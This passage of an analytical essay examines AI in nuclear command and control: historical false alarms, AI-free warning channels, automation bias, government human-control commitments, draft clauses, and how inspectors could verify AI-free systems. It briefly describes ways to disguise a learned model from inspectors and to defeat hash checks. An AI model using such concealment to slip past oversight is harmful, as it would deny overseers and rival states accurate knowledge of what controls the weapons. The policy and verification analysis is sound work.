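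People further from the sensors seem to have been easier to convince. The National Security Archive quotes a second-hand account by Robert Gates, later defence secretary. In Gates's telling, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone that night of about 250 missiles, then of 2,200, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he planned to call the president, he learned from a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

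Lin argues that an AI that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape behind the 1979 false alarm for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains, by definition, the sensor data that a real attack would produce. In Lin's view, recognising the false alarm required someone or something that could consider information beyond the sensor data.

The memo to Carter supports a narrower claim. The officers could check the warning without looking outside the sensor data, because the test data had not reached the sensors' own reports. Lin is very likely right about an AI that received only NORAD's processed picture, since it would have had no data contradicting that picture. An AI that also received the direct feeds would have had the same contradictory data as the officers, and even a few lines of ordinary code could have flagged the discrepancy.

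It is less clear whether a learned model would have given the contradiction enough weight. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that there is fortunately little data on failures of early-warning systems, so developers would have to simulate them. A model trained mostly on simulated attacks would have learned what an attack looks like from data much like the 1979 scenario, and it might have rated that scenario a near-perfect match. It would have learned to distrust a display showing an attack that the sensors had not detected only if its developers had included that combination. Lin's conclusion is too strong to apply to every possible AI, but it is a good reason to be careful about where an AI gets its data.

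### Which designs would have helped

The parallel channel would have helped most in 1979, and a version of it did help. Isolating NORAD from outside AI would not have helped, because the false data originated inside NORAD. The episode would have been prevented if the test computers had been isolated from the live ones, which is why NORAD separated them afterwards. If the AI had been an optional layer, operators could have turned it off, but the conventional display would still have shown the false missiles.

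A rule against automatic action could have limited the reaction to the error, though it would not have exposed the error itself. SAC adopted such a rule after June 1980, when a faulty chip twice put false missile counts into NORAD's messages. Until then, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, and crews started their engines both times. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

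A parallel channel that used the same satellites would not have caught the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had produced a false signal in the sensors themselves, so the raw data would have been as misleading as the processed data. Only another kind of sensor could have contradicted the data, and ground radars would have needed several more minutes. Petrov relied partly on strategic reasoning. If people start a war, he said in a remark quoted by the Arms Control Association, "they don't start it with only five missiles". That reasoning was sensible in 1983 but would be a poor permanent rule, because a state might one day begin with a small strike.

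For missile warning, the parallel channel is the design most worth funding, and it should include two kinds of sensor. Isolation suits the transmission of launch orders, where messages are short and crews need little outside information. Intelligence analysts need a lot of outside information, so engineers can probably achieve no more than an optional layer there. A rule against automatic action takes so little to adopt that every function should have one, but it should not count as a separation by itself.

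### How the human fallback decays

All of these designs need people who can do the work without AI, but those people are likely to get worse at it the longer AI does it for them. Automation bias is part of the reason, and more accurate AI can increase it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good warning model would be constantly accurate in this way, because it would correctly report no attack for years on end.

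Skills also fade without practice. The best-known measurement is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline, and finding growths during a colonoscopy is different from reading a warning display.

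Warning crews get much of their practice from false detections. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of conference, in 1979, and another 78 about possible threats to North America, which is more than four a day in total. If five crews shared the work equally, each would handle one on most days. If an AI filter then removed 95 percent of the cases, each crew would have less work, but it would handle only one case about every three weeks and be less prepared for a filter failure.

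Staff cuts are harder to reverse, since a training course can't bring back people who have left. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If Maven stopped working, the corps would have to find roughly 2,000 more people to do the same work. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, adds that officers and soldiers can question a reckless order or refuse an unlawful one. A military that replaces them with obedient machines also loses that check.

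### Experiments on trust in AI

Military personnel have shown less automation bias in experiments than these arguments suggest. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task. Each cadet made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and education and had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken algorithm, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

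The result suggests that training helps, but the comparison cannot prove it. People who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways, and the cadets took the survey later, when everyone had had more time to get used to chatbots. The cadets were also volunteers. About 45 percent of those invited took part, and they typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, with only a tiny course bonus at stake.

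*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes a more realistic test. The researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting tool that a military had used and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice too readily. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

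This is hard to reconcile with press reports from Gaza that operators approved some of Lavender's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. Even if the claim was right, the experiment could still be sound, because participants who know researchers are watching may take more care than officers with a long queue of targets.

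Aversion to automated systems can be as deadly as excessive trust in them. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In Australian Army Research Centre simulations, people also sometimes gave no weight to what an AI told them.

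Commanders therefore shouldn't assume that officers will defer to AI or that they will be sceptical of it. Trust varies with training, the stakes and the design of the display, and a military can study all three in its own crews. None of these experiments tested a missile warning crew facing a four-minute deadline after months of faultless AI performance, the situation most likely to produce automation bias in nuclear warning.

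### The switch-off test

A military can find out whether its fallback works by turning the AI off during an exercise. Before the test, the commander writes down what the function must still achieve. The warning team, for example, might have to report by minute four and miss no more than a stated share of simulated launches. This standard should be based on what the mission requires, not on the AI's usual performance, because a fallback can be worse than the AI and still be good enough.

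Engineers then disable the AI models on a copy of the system. They also have to delete the models' recent outputs, since a crew that still has this morning's AI-ranked list of suspicious sites is not working without AI. Evaluators feed in simulated attacks, false alarms and long quiet periods, and record how long the crew takes, what it misses and what it wrongly reports. Some faults appear only at this stage, such as a display that freezes because it is waiting for data from a model several steps upstream.

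An ordinary night shift should take the test, because results from a hand-picked team with a week's notice are worth little. The test should run long enough for fatigue and backlogs to build up. In some runs, evaluators should leave the AI on and make it give wrong answers, to see whether anyone notices. They also need to repeat the test after major software updates and staff cuts, perhaps within a government-wide fail-safe review.

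An illustration with invented numbers shows how a function can fail. An intelligence centre receives 10,000 satellite images a day. It used to have 40 analysts who each read 250, enough to cover them all. AI now does the screening and only two analysts remain. Together they can read 500 images a day, so switching off the AI leaves

500 / 10,000 = 5 percent coverage.

The pile of unread images grows by 9,500 a day. After a week it reaches 66,500, which would take the two analysts 133 days to read. If one image shows something vital and the analysts choose at random, they have a 5 percent chance of reading it on the day it arrives.

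Experienced analysts would start with known missile bases and command posts rather than choosing at random. The centre therefore passes the test, despite its 5 percent coverage, if the mission only requires one image a day of each of 400 such sites, but it fails badly if the mission is to find launchers that have left their bases. In that case, the commander has to bring back analysts or admit that the function needs AI.

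### When the slower channel adds risk

Supporters of AI in missile warning can object that a slower AI-free channel might make nuclear war more likely, by missing an attack or using up the time a president needs to think. STRATCOM wants AI partly to speed up human decisions, and Agahi says AI could also process more data than analysts can handle in a crisis and recognise when a sensor is faulty. Technical faults caused several past false alarms, so a warning centre without AI might have more false alarms.

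Engineers can avoid most of the delay by running the channels at the same time. Suppose the AI needs 30 seconds to assess a launch and the AI-free crew needs three minutes. The report takes three and a half minutes if the crew waits for the AI to finish, but only three if they start together. Both times meet the four-minute mark in Blair's timeline. Engineers can also give the AI-free channel a narrower job. A few satellites and radars with fixed-threshold software could be enough to detect whether missiles are heading for the country, and AI could help with everything else. This would fit the view in Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) that AI is most beneficial in narrow functions with redundancy and oversight built in.

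Missed attacks are a harder problem, because someone has to decide what happens when the channels disagree. Suppose each channel misses 5 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 cases without an attack, and that their errors are independent. If a warning requires both channels to agree, false alarms fall to one in a million, but the centre misses 9.75 percent of attacks, nearly twice as many as with one channel. If either channel is enough, the centre misses only 0.25 percent of attacks, but false alarms double to about two in 1,000. Requiring agreement also means that the AI channel can block a warning by failing to detect an attack, so the warning function is not AI-free.

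The best solution is probably to set different rules for different actions. An alert from the AI alone could justify waking advisers or sending bomber crews to their planes, since people can reverse those steps. The formal assessment for the president would depend only on the AI-free channel. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because an opponent may notice them and respond.

Disagreement between the channels also takes up staff attention. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" at the command posts after staff had recognised the June 1980 warning as false. They asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack while looking for the source of the bad data. A second channel would make such disagreements more common, so crews would have to practise handling them.

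How much a delay matters depends on the weapons that the warning is meant to protect. The United States has missile submarines at sea, so a president who lost a few minutes might lose the chance to launch land-based missiles but could still retaliate. Lin therefore argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering a state's forces, and notes that giving up silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings. The objection about delay is strongest for a state with a small arsenal that a first strike could destroy. Such a state could more easily accept a slower AI-free channel if it first made its weapons harder to destroy.

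## Writing a commitment that says which functions stay AI-free

A useful commitment names the functions that will stay AI-free, so that engineers know which software to leave out and critics know what would violate it. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published such a commitment. Most have instead promised that humans will stay in control, but a human can be in control of a system that uses AI extensively.

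In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects government statements on the subject, including those of every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea.

### What each government has promised

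The American commitment is one of the broadest. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the warning team's report and perhaps an intelligence briefing. But the Pentagon gets to decide which actions are "critical", and it has not published a list.

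"Human in the loop" is also a vague term. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which concerns weapons, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve each attack. This distinction fits an anti-aircraft battery much better than a warning centre, where nobody is engaging a target. An officer who reads an AI's assessment aloud to the president's advisers is arguably in the loop. Lin considers it clear that the loop includes the launch decision, but unclear whether it includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets.

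Britain made two different promises in 2022. Its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, published in June, promised "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording openly leaves room for AI, even in the warning chain, as long as the prime minister decides. Two months later Britain joined France and the United States in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In wording close to the American formula, the three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the working paper doesn't mention AI. France referred to the same commitment in its report to the 2026 conference.

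The joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 was much narrower. They affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers the decision but not what informs it or, read literally, the transmission of the order. The Chinese account, which Lin quotes, adds that humans should have this control "instead of AI". In a white paper a year later, China wrote that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep all relevant weapons systems under control, which also leaves out the information a leader receives. As of November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), it was unclear whether either country had done anything to carry out the joint statement.

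Russia made its statement later, in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. It said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict control by the top leadership. *Messages from Moscow* (strategicsimplicity, 2026), a commentary on the report, calls the statement encouraging and apparently the first of its kind from Russia. "Field" could cover everything from a submarine's reactor to the launch order, but "decisive" still allows machines to do any amount of work that is not considered decisive.

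India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use. Like the United States, Britain and France, it also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the phrase about informing and executing decisions, so on paper Pakistan has accepted a wider principle than India or China.

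### What American law adds

All of these are statements of policy, which the next government can drop. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 is more durable, because only Congress can repeal it. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions in executing a president's decision. It also mentions validating communications from command authorities, another part of execution. But it does not cover informing the decision, so it is narrower than the 2022 review. It is also weak for a law, since it contains no explicit prohibition, penalty or restriction on spending.

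A bill introduced in both houses in April 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu among others, would have barred federal spending on the use of autonomous weapons systems, without meaningful human control, to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. A spending ban has practical force because officials who sign contracts have to obey it. However, the bill applied to autonomous weapons systems, so it probably would not have covered a planning tool that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve.

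The Congressional Research Service describes two provisions on nuclear risk reduction in the committee versions of the fiscal 2027 act. One calls for a report from the Pentagon and the other for a briefing. Neither would restrict AI.

The executive branch has kept the principle but changed the wording. The Pentagon decided in 2026 to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), so the 2022 document remains the last formal Nuclear Posture Review. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT conference that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, dropping the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". The new promise can be read as wider, because it no longer exempts actions that are not critical. Read strictly,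 however, it is weaker, because one person anywhere in the informing stage would satisfy it. The administration may only have meant to shorten the sentence, but a future official could use the strict reading to defend a highly automated system.

### What happened to the international texts

The American formula has fared badly in larger negotiations. In 2023 the State Department drafted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that any government can endorse. The original draft included the sentence about informing and executing nuclear decisions as a best practice, but Shanahan reports that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. It relies on words such as "responsible" and "appropriate", which Lin notes each state can interpret for itself. Kimball says that diplomatic efforts to advance the declaration's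 principles have stalled under the second Trump administration.

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), a resolution that Mexico sponsored, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which no such system may start a nuclear-use decision by itself, and asks them to explain voluntarily how they put those policies into practice. The resolution is wider than the Biden-Xi statement because it covers whole systems and not just the final decision. But it accepts that the systems may contain AI, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

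The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among those that voted against, and China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained. The preamble cites the promises of the United States, China, France and Britain, but the four may have objected to the word "demands", to the request to publish their methods, or to other states setting rules for their nuclear systems.

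Many states seem to have withheld support from the resolution because it dealt with nuclear weapons. In committee a month earlier, it had passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, while a broader resolution on military AI had passed by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly put the nuclear question on its agenda again for 2026.

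The 2026 NPT Review Conference came closer to putting the principle in a text that the nuclear powers might have accepted. Many states supported the first draft's language on keeping nuclear weapons under effective human control, and several wanted it to explicitly mention decisions on their use (Arms Control Association, *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*). A later draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for reducing the risks of AI. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, reports that the next draft, circulated the day before the conference ended, replaced all of this with a general reference to discussing emerging technologies.

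InDepthNews writes that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts. This is only one source, but the claim fits Russia's record. In a 2024 comment to the UN, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar concepts into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia seems willing to describe its own practice but not to accept a common standard for it. The conference adopted nothing, which Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute largely to a sentence about Iran.

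In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the subjects as UN reform, fuel, international courts and nuclear war, and does not include AI.

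| Text | What it covers | Does it reach upstream intelligence? | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of nuclear weapons | No | No |
| US-UK-French working paper, August 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute a decision | Possibly, through "informing" | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions | Possibly | No |
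| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Mainly execution of the president's decisions | No | It is law, but only states a policy |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Responsibility and control of weapons systems | No | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Only where an intelligence system belongs to them | No |
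| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | No |
| US NPT report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Possibly | No |

### One approval at the end of an automated chain

Lin's main objection is that a government could keep most of these promises while automating nearly everything. His example is a fully automated chain from the sensors to a recommendation, which the leader then approves.

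Such a system would comply with the Biden-Xi and Indian statements because a human made the decision, and with the British strategy because political control remained with the prime minister. If the leader had to give a code and crews had to turn keys, it would also comply with the principle in Section 1638. The 2022 American review is harder to satisfy, since it requires a human in each critical action that informs the decision. But a government could add an officer who glances at the AI's assessment and forwards it, and argue that this met the requirement.

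The leader's approval protects against error only if the leader can tell a false alarm from a real attack. Suppose a leader sees only the AI's recommendations and rejects half of them at random. Half of the false alarms would still lead to a launch, and half of the real attacks would go unanswered. If the leader instead followed an independent report that correctly identified 90 percent of false alarms and 95 percent of real attacks, only 10 percent of false alarms would lead to a launch, and only 5 percent of real attacks would be wrongly dismissed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why independent information matters more than the formal power to reject a recommendation.

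Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". He admits they have no firm definitions but thinks they at least direct attention to what the human is supposed to do. Russia's objection to such terms is partly fair, because two governments could agree to the same wording and build very different systems. A drafter can avoid the problem by requiring something an engineer can test, such as a warning report that does not depend on AI.

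No state is known to have built the chain in Lin's example, and Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision itself. The objection is about what the promises would allow later, under a government with different views or in an arms race.

### Three places to draw the line

A commitment could bar AI from only the launch decision and its execution, from warning and attack assessment as well, or from every input to the decision. Broader commitments protect more of the decision, but their boundaries are harder to define and check.

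| AI-free part | What it leaves open to AI | Hardest question for the drafter | What a checker would have to examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch decision and execution | Warning, options and intelligence | Does choosing the route for a launch order count as execution? | Code checks, message software and launch equipment |
| Those two, plus warning and attack assessment | Intelligence and planning | Where does warning begin in a sensor that conventional forces also use? | Satellites, ground stations, radars and the software that combines their data |
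| Every input | Nothing, in principle | How far back does an input go? | Every intelligence office, supplier and outside source |

The narrowest commitment would cover roughly the last ten minutes of Blair's timeline, from when the president names an option to when missiles leave their silos. A state would lose little by keeping learned models out of this stage, except perhaps in routing, where officers at Air Force Global Strike Command want to use AI.

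Adding warning and assessment to the commitment extends it to the first fifteen minutes and to much more equipment. If engineers had added a learned filter to a warning satellite for conventional military purposes, the drafter would have to choose between banning the filter and requiring a second feed that bypasses it.

The widest line has no starting time, so it covers a briefing that a leader remembers from three weeks ago if that briefing relied on a database updated with AI last year. It also covers material from outside the government, such as newspaper articles that journalists wrote with AI.

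### A clause for each line

The sample clauses below define AI by technique and call any software that meets the definition a "learned model". A real commitment would need an annex to settle borderline cases.

**Clause 1: launch decision and execution.** *No learned model may choose a nuclear option, confirm the leader's identity, or write, route, authenticate or carry out a launch order. An authorised person must choose the option and approve the order. Other software may assist.*

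**Clause 2: warning and attack assessment.** *Clause 1 applies. The warning team must also record its own judgement of whether an attack is under way, using data that no learned model has selected, altered or interpreted. The leader must receive this judgement before choosing an option. Other warning channels may use learned models.*

**Clause 3: every input.** *Clauses 1 and 2 apply. In addition, no information that leaders or their advisers use when considering nuclear weapons may depend on a learned model at any earlier stage.*

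Suppose a language model condenses forty intelligence reports into one page during a slow crisis. The page includes a false claim that an enemy has moved nuclear warheads to its missile units. An officer skims the page and passes it on. The next day, the leader cites it as the main reason for ordering a limited nuclear strike.

Clause 1 does not prevent this, because a human chose the option and humans carried out the order. Clause 2 does not prevent it either, because no attack was under way for the warning team to report, and the clause does not cover intelligence about an enemy's preparations. A drafter could extend Clause 2 to any claim that an enemy is preparing a nuclear attack, but most intelligence about a nuclear rival could bear on such a claim, so the extended clause would be close to Clause 3.

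Clause 3 does forbid the page, but it would be very hard to obey. The officer would have to know how analysts produced all forty reports. If one analyst had used machine translation, the page would break the clause even if a human had written the summary. If staff discovered the problem after the leader had read the page, they could withdraw it, but the leader would still know what it said. A government that adopted Clause 3 would probably break it every day without knowing, and its officers would soon stop taking it seriously.

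For intelligence, a duty on people would work better than a ban on software:

**Alternative to Clause 3.** *Anyone who passes on a claim that depends on a learned model must say so, name the model, and state whether a person has checked the claim against the original source. No one may offer an unchecked claim of this kind to the leader as a reason for using nuclear weapons.*

Under this rule the page could still reach the leader, but with a label. Before anyone used the page to argue for a strike, a person would have to look for the evidence in the reports about the warheads. The rule adds this check to Shanahan's proposal that analysts disclose their use of generative AI. It would not make intelligence AI-free, and a government that adopted it should not claim that it did. The rule would fail if an analyst lied about checking or checked carelessly.

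Kimball proposes keeping AI-assisted early-warning software physically disconnected from launch authority, which resembles Clause 1. He would also bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from adaptive targeting during a war. None of the three ordinary lines treats targeting separately, but banning AI from it could prevent a case where a leader deliberately chooses an option without knowing that software put the wrong place on that option's target list.

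Lin is more open to AI in planning, and gives the example of working out the best flight path for a cruise missile before a conflict. The two views are compatible if a commitment distinguishes choosing a target from planning how to reach it. A drafter could add to Clause 1 that no learned model may propose or rank nuclear targets. Target databases would still be a problem, because planners could pick a site by hand from a list that an image-recognition model had helped compile.

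### The case for a narrow line

Supporters of a narrow line can argue that AI may make nuclear war less likely if it improves warning. Shanahan, who worries a great deal about AI's indirect influence, accepts that it could add stability by improving early warning and the tracking of other states' forces. Lin suggests that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster.

In Blair's timeline, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite data and their report, and the president has about seven minutes to deliberate. If AI cut the teams' work to one minute, the president could have about nine minutes, nearly 30 percent more. That would be valuable, but AI could not make the ground radars detect the missiles sooner, because the missiles first have to rise above the horizon.

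But extra minutes help only if the warning is right, and commanders might use them to speed up the whole process instead of giving them to the president. Kimball warns that a faster tempo could weaken human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. Clause 2 also avoids most of the conflict, because it allows an AI channel to run beside the AI-free one.

A narrow ban is also easier for a state to keep. If a ban covers a few dozen programs, engineers can list them and lawyers can recognise a breach. A ban that covers every input may sound stronger but give less protection, because officials will make exceptions until nobody knows what it means. This seems to me the best argument for a narrow ban, but it does not show that a government should have no rules for AI use outside the ban.

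A narrow line also allows AI that strengthens control over the weapons. Lin describes software that would continuously review information about people who work with nuclear weapons and flag possible problems, such as money trouble or drug use, for a human to examine. AI could also help recognise people entering a weapons site, for example by how they walk. A blanket ban on AI in nuclear command could block these uses, but none of the sample clauses would. Clause 1 does keep AI out of confirming the leader's identity, where secret codes already give an exact answer.

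### The case for a wide line

The opposing argument is that a decision is only as sound as the information behind it. Shanahan says that leaders must understand what role AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. A president could keep every promise about human control and still order retaliation for an attack that never happened. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 shows that the danger extends beyond missile warning, since a chatbot's mistake reached commanders as ordinary intelligence.

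Defenders of a narrow line can reply that human intelligence has been badly wrong too, so AI-free inputs are not necessarily reliable. Banning AI could even make some inputs worse. If an enemy released a fake video of its leader announcing a nuclear attack, analysts might need a learned model to detect the forgery quickly, but Clause 3 would bar them from telling the president what the model had found.

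These replies make a convincing case against a total ban, but they don't resolve the concern behind it. Inputs matter, and existing promises mostly don't cover them. The most sensible commitment would combine Clause 1, Clause 2 and the rule on labelling and checking, so that each function gets the strictest rule people could realistically follow. Clause 2 would cost the most because it requires separate data feeds and trained crews. A state with few warning sensors might have to accept Clause 1 alone until it could build them.

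The parts could also take different legal forms. Kimball considers changeable national policies inadequate and wants legislation and international agreements. Clause 1 is simple enough for a law that bans spending on any system that violates it, and the United States could pass such a law without waiting for China or Russia. Clause 2 would fit better in a military directive at first, because engineers will need to revise its technical details as sensors change. The labelling rule would have to cover intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, so in the United States it would need a presidential order or an act of Congress.

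## Checking another state's claim to be AI-free

A government can make itself safer by keeping AI out of its launch orders, even if no one else believes it has done so. But to reassure a rival, it needs to offer evidence that the rival can check. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

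### Why software is hard to inspect

Lin notes that under earlier nuclear agreements, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, and each side could watch the other's missile tests. But AI work happens indoors, much of it in civilian companies, and a command post looks the same from space whatever software its computers run. Lin thinks sending inspectors inside wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code running on it. Even then, a determined state could fairly easily disguise the code's purpose. For example, engineers could store a learned filter's weights in a file labelled "radar calibration" and multiply them by incoming signals in a program that resembles ordinary signal processing. They could also show inspectors clean code and replace it the next day.

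Secrecy is another obstacle. Counting missiles doesn't help anyone stop them from launching, but an inspector who reads the software that authenticates launch orders might learn how to block or forge an order, which would put both halves of always/never at risk. Fujimoto and Benz list the exposure of military weaknesses among the common objections to arms control. The objection is unusually strong here because the inspector would come from the country most likely to exploit the information.

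Saltini and Pan (2024) share much of Lin's pessimism. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, they write that there is "no simple way to verify" promises of human control, and that bans on particular kinds of AI would be exceedingly difficult to check. They would prefer that states agree on a numerical safety goal, such as keeping the yearly risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million. But a rival would find compliance with that goal at least as hard to check, because calculating the risk requires failure rates for secret equipment and the people who run it.

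Lin's argument is convincing for a large body of unfamiliar software. It is weaker for claims about wires, switches and people, which an inspector can check without reading code. It also assumes that the inspector bears the whole burden of proof. An agreement could instead require certain computers to run only short programs that the host state can explain line by line, and treat anything unexplained, such as a file of a million numbers, as a violation regardless of its label.

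### Inspecting only the parts that matter

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asks whether a system contains AI and, if so, which functions that AI could command. Lin cites the report, but Mittelsteadt is more hopeful. He had military drones in mind rather than nuclear command, and his main idea is that inspectors don't need to read all of a machine's software. The inspection would go like this:

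1. The states agree on the functions that AI must not control, such as firing a weapon.
2. The host divides the system into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. The operating system would normally stay secret.
3. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.
4. They check the verification zone for AI and trace where its instructions come from.
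5. If an instruction could come from a quarantine zone, the function fails. If every instruction comes from a person or from another inspected part, it passes.

The host can separate the zones by leaving no physical connection between them or by using what Mittelsteadt calls a verification checkpoint. Every instruction has to pass through this program, which rejects those from unauthorised sources and is short enough for inspectors to read in full. A mixed version could let through target coordinates from an AI but block its order to fire.

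The method suits launch orders fairly well. The verification zone could contain the terminal where an officer enters the order, the program that formats the message, and the equipment that checks the codes. The planning computers could stay secret as long as inspectors confirmed that those computers could not send an order. This would test much of the narrowest sample commitment, which keeps learned models out of the launch decision and its execution, but it would not show what the officer had read before entering the order.

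Missile warning is a worse fit because it delivers information rather than an instruction. If a missile track comes from a secret processing centre, inspectors have to assume that AI helped produce it. The host could extend the verification zone back to the sensors, but that would expose some of its most sensitive software to a rival. Inspectors also can't visit a satellite in orbit, and its operators can change its software from the ground.

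Mittelsteadt accepts that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide into zones, and expects states to introduce zones gradually as they build new systems. The United States is replacing much of its NC3 now, so it could add them more cheaply this decade than next. He also accepts that opening a zone to inspectors makes a cyberattack easier, and leaves governments to decide whether the agreement is worth that risk.

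Inspectors could instead look for AI chips, which perform many calculations in parallel and have fast access to memory. If a subsystem contains none and has no outside connection, it probably isn't running demanding AI. Inspecting circuit boards would reveal much less about the host's secrets than reading code. But ordinary processors can also run AI, only more slowly, so Mittelsteadt recommends chip inspections as an initial check.

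### Detecting changes after the inspectors leave

An inspection can only establish what the system is like that day. To detect later changes, Mittelsteadt suggests cryptographic hashing, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, even the smallest change gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Inspectors would hash the approved code, take the string home, and hash the code again on their next visit. If the strings differ, the code has changed.

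The mathematics of hashing is very reliable. Mittelsteadt points out that Bitcoin depends on the same kind of function, and that nobody has broken it despite the large financial reward for doing so. The computer that does the hashing is the weak point, because a rigged one could run new code and report the old hash. Inspectors would need to read the memory with their own equipment, which the host would suspect of carrying spyware. They would also have to compile the source code themselves to confirm that the computer runs the code they read. Every legitimate security patch changes the hash, so the method works best for software that rarely changes, such as a launch-code checker.

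Mittelsteadt also suggests obfuscation, which scrambles code so that it still runs but nobody can understand it. Inspectors could then keep a complete copy for comparison. This looks like a poor choice for nuclear command. In 2021 an attacker needed only about a day to undo the best techniques, and inspectors who can't understand the code can't confirm that it contains no learned model.

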